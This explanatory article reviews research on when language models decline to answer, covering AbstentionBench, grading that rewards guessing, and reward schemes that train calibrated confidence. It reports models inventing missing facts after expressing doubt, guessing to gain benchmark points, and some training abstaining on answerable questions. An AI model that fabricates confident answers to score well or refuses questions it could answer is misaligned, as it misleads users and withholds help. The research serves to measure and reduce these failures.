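Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and concluded that the leading ones struggled with every scenario except questions with unknown answers. Models were nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions, but almost never abstained on medical questions after the researchers had removed all the patient's details. Size made little difference. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the unanswerable questions.

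The good results on questions with unknown answers do not show that models decline to forecast. The test's definition of abstaining includes caveats, partial answers and approximate figures with a disclaimer, so a model that answered every question about the future with a careful probability could score as well as one that always answered "I don't know".

Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from and found that training models to reason at length made them abstain less.

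| Model | Abstained when it should have | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 43% | 80% |

The average drop was 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original rate. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. But reasoning doesn't necessarily have this effect. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions and answered 80% of the others correctly.

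Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. The researchers labeled 300 replies by hand, using half to refine the judge and half to test it. The judge agreed with their labels 88% of the time and identified 83% of the real abstentions. GPT-4o was hardly better as a judge, at 89%. The judge is also told whether the model was supposed to abstain, which could sway its verdict on borderline replies. Judging errors could therefore explain differences of a few points between models, but they are much less likely to explain a drop of 24 points.

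A longer set of instructions made models abstain more often without causing many unnecessary abstentions. But under those instructions, a model should say "I don't know" and not guess when the evidence is insufficient. A developer who used them to raise a model's AbstentionBench score would also be telling it not to forecast.

### Newer models

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three leading models from late 2025 on one dataset from each scenario. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have.

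| Kind of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answers | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Controversial questions | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Stories about people with a detail missing | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Math problems with a fact missing | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premises | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Stale information | 73% | 36% | 20% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per row, so small differences are not meaningful. The broad pattern resembles the older one, with good results on questions whose answers are unknown and weak results on questions with false premises.

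The last row may be misleading. Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low score to overconfidence about facts that change. But in the original benchmark, a question counts as stale if its answer changed between late October and mid-December 2024. If Pan and colleagues kept those labels, a model trained on later text could know the new answer and lose credit for giving it.

They also say that Gemini 3 abstained far too much on controversial questions, because it got only 50% of the answerable ones right. But by their own figures, every one of its abstentions in that set was warranted, so it can't have abstained on any question it should have answered. The 50% could also be based on as few as four questions.

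### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

AbstentionBench is unusual in giving credit for expressing doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular tests and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" lower than an answer containing made-up facts.

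The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

When a model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, that guess earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Across 365 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about one point more than a model that always declines, but it would also give about 364 false birthdays. Under this grading, guessing raises the expected score whenever a guess has any chance of being right.

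Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests that penalize false answers may not help much either if the tests developers care about most continue to reward guessing. They want the scoring of those main tests to change.

### The confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. If the target is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right should then answer if

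p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − t(1 − p) > 0, which simplifies to

p > t.

| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3. A target of 0% is the same as right-or-wrong grading. Some human exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

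The target works like the cake seller's threshold, except that the tester chooses it. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty for a mistake would ideally reflect the harm it causes in real life, but that harm varies too much between users. They therefore want the instructions to state the target, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A single model can then do best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. If the target is hidden, a model that declines more often does better on some tests, and one that answers more often does better on others.

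This rule discourages wild guesses, but it can't score an estimate like "about 30%" because it recognizes only a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model thinks the chance of a rate cut is 30%, it is 70% sure that the answer is "no". It should say "no" at a target of 50% and "I don't know" at 75%. Neither reply gives the user the 30% estimate. A plain "no" could mean a 30% chance or a 2% chance, and someone with a large loan might want to prepare for the first but not the second.

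Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories are incomplete and that stating probabilities can sometimes be useful. They also point out that stated probabilities can sound absurd, such as a model being "1/365 certain" that Kalai was born on a particular day. This objection is fair for birthdays but much weaker for forecasts.

### Training a model to decline

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, this method has the same flaw as right-or-wrong tests.

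The simplest remedy is to reward declining more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 1 point for success, 0 for an error and *c*, an amount in between, for declining. An attempt with probability *p* of success earns *p* points on average, so the model should decline whenever *p* is less than *c*. This is equivalent to the earlier confidence target, with points on a different scale.

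In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward often failed. The researchers trained a small program to find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square nearby. With a reward of 0.1 for retreating, it almost never retreated. With 0.3 or more, it soon retreated every time. In one run, a language model trained on math problems also ended up always declining. A model that almost always declines has few successes for training to reinforce.

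Arora and colleagues fixed this by training the model to maximize

(1 − c) × ln(chance of success) + c × ln(1 − chance of error).

The logarithm gives much more weight to rare successes. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% increases its logarithm by 0.69, as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so the training keeps pushing the model to attempt some problems even when it declines most of them.

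Researchers trained a small Qwen model on math problems with instructions that set five levels of caution, from always attempting an answer to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On problems from the AIME, a difficult American math competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points, so the model avoided about 23 wrong answers for every right one it lost. In its written reasoning, the model often noted that it might need a more advanced technique and then wrote "I don't know", whereas a model trained only for right answers would say that it was guessing and then guess.

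Rewarding a model for declining can even help it succeed more often. In the game Minesweeper, players uncover squares while avoiding hidden mines. A model that earned half a point for surviving without finishing completed 77.4% of its games, compared with 67.4% for a model rewarded only for finishing. Arora and colleagues suspect that careful play kept the first model in positions where it could still win.

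Pan and colleagues tried to make the reward for declining depend on the question. They started with a simpler scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. They then estimated how often the model's attempts at each question succeeded, and raised the reward for declining on questions it usually got wrong. This beat the simpler scheme on 17 of 31 parts of AbstentionBench, which is about what would be expected by chance.

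### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can instead train the model to give an answer and the probability that it is right. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a small Qwen model to follow a confidence target that varied by question. The model largely ignored the target and declined too often even at 0%, where wrong guesses carry no penalty.

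They then asked the model for a stated confidence *p* and worked out what it would earn if they applied every possible target in turn. At targets up to *p* the model's answer counts, and at higher targets it counts as declining. To keep the penalties from becoming enormous near 100%, they rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, which leaves the best decision at each target unchanged. Averaged over all targets from 0% to 100%, the rewards are

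Right answer: 1 − (1 − p)²

Wrong answer: −p².

The model therefore earns 1 point for being right, minus the squared error of its stated confidence (the Brier score). So a test that used every confidence target would reward an honest probability, but a test with a single target gives the model no way to state one.

Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right. Its average reward for two stated probabilities is

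Says 30%: 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09

Says 50%: 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.05.

The model loses nearly half the reward if it exaggerates its confidence. Wu and colleagues trained the model with this rule on math problems and tested it on 100 new, very hard ones. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means the stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

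| Model | Correct answers | Right answer had higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model before training | 29% | 72% |
| After training for right answers only | 36% | 79% |
| After training for right answers and honest confidence | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 71% |

The training made the model much better at detecting its own mistakes and no worse at math. GPT-5 solved far more of the problems, but its stated confidence predicted less reliably which of its answers were right.

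Arora and colleagues compared training a model to decline with a similar method, in which the model states its confidence and answers only if that confidence clears a fixed cutoff. Training the model to decline gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But a model trained only to decline doesn't state a probability, so different users can't apply different cutoffs to it.

### Training on real outcomes

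Math problems have known answers, so training on them doesn't directly teach a model about events that nobody can know yet. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on past news instead. They used other language models to turn about 248,000 articles, published between June 2023 and April 2025, into about 52,000 forecasting questions. One later question, written by the same method but not used for training, was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. For each question, the model had to give its best guess and the probability that the guess was right.

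More than 40% of the automatically written questions selected contained the answer word for word, and the researchers rewrote or removed them. Training on the uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

The researchers compared three rewards. Rewarding only right answers made the model's forecasts badly overconfident, and they scored worse than if it had given every guess a probability of zero. Kalai and colleagues would expect this effect.

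The second reward, derived by Wu and colleagues, encourages honest probabilities but gives very few points for a guess that is unlikely to be right. If the best guess has a 10% chance of being right and the model reports that probability, it scores 0.1² = 0.01 points on average, compared with 0 for writing "Unknown" with a probability of zero. Because naming someone added so little to its score, the model wrote "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

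The third reward added a point for each right answer. The same 10% guess now earned 0.11 points on average, and the share of "Unknown" replies fell to about 4%. The added point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still earns most by stating its true confidence. This version had the most accurate guesses, and its probabilities were as good as the second version's.

A change in the reward can therefore determine whether a model declines or names an unlikely answer, even if the best probability for it to state stays the same. For the prime minister question, a list of plausible names with their probabilities would help more than "Unknown".

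The final model had 8 billion parameters. On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier-type score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. A few larger models did better than it on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

Chandak and colleagues point out that a developer can make such a forecaster decline by replacing its answer with "I do not know" whenever its probability is below 10%. The developer can't recover a probability from "I do not know", so training a model to estimate leaves more choices.

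### Declining too often

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's over-abstention rate as the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues instead report precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted. Precision was close to 100% on most of their datasets, so they concluded that models rarely abstain too much.

That conclusion may not hold in ordinary use. When few questions are unanswerable, most of a model's abstentions can be mistaken. The same is true of its corrections when few questions have a false premise.

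Training can also make a model abstain too much. When Pan and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers, it got 70% of the answerable questions in one dataset right, compared with at least 87% after every other training method they tried. That gap is only about four questions, but they found the model abstaining on questions it could have answered.

These measurements are harder to interpret because their broad definition of abstaining can include hedged answers. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model replies, "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain," a judge may count the reply as an unnecessary abstention, even though the user gets the right answer and loses much less than if the model had refused. A forecaster that gives a probability for every future event might likewise appear to abstain constantly, even though it never withholds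 an answer.

### Do these skills carry over to other questions?

Training on one kind of question seems to help with others, though unevenly. Arora and colleagues tested their math-trained model on AbstentionBench, which includes history, medicine and moral dilemmas. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. The score rose from 0.47 when the model was instructed to use a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest level, compared with 0.59 for a standard Qwen model of the same size. The instruction therefore also worked on subjects that the training hadn't covered.

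Wu and colleagues gave their math-trained model SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Its confidence became a better guide to which answers were right, with the measure in the table above rising from 56% to 70%. But the model still overestimated how often it was right. It got only about 6% of the answers right, and its stated confidence was off by about 46 percentage points on average. The researchers describe this as rivaling leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was off by 45 points, but that is a weak comparison because GPT-5 was off by only 10. If the small model had stated 6% confidence every time, its Brier score would have improved from 0.341 to about 0.055.

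Chandak and colleagues found that training on news forecasts also improved calibration on SimpleQA and on two tests of academic knowledge. This is encouraging because those questions aren't about the future, but it doesn't show that the model would give good probabilities on questions about another person's motives or a dispute that nobody can settle. Researchers have few outcomes to check for questions like these.

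Learning to decline may not improve a model's probabilities. After Aggarwal trained a small model to decline unpredictable questions, the model was still badly overconfident on answerable ones when it had to answer without reasoning first. AbstentionBench wouldn't reveal that problem, because its judge doesn't assess whether a stated probability is accurate. A developer who trains a model to decline would have to test its forecasts separately.
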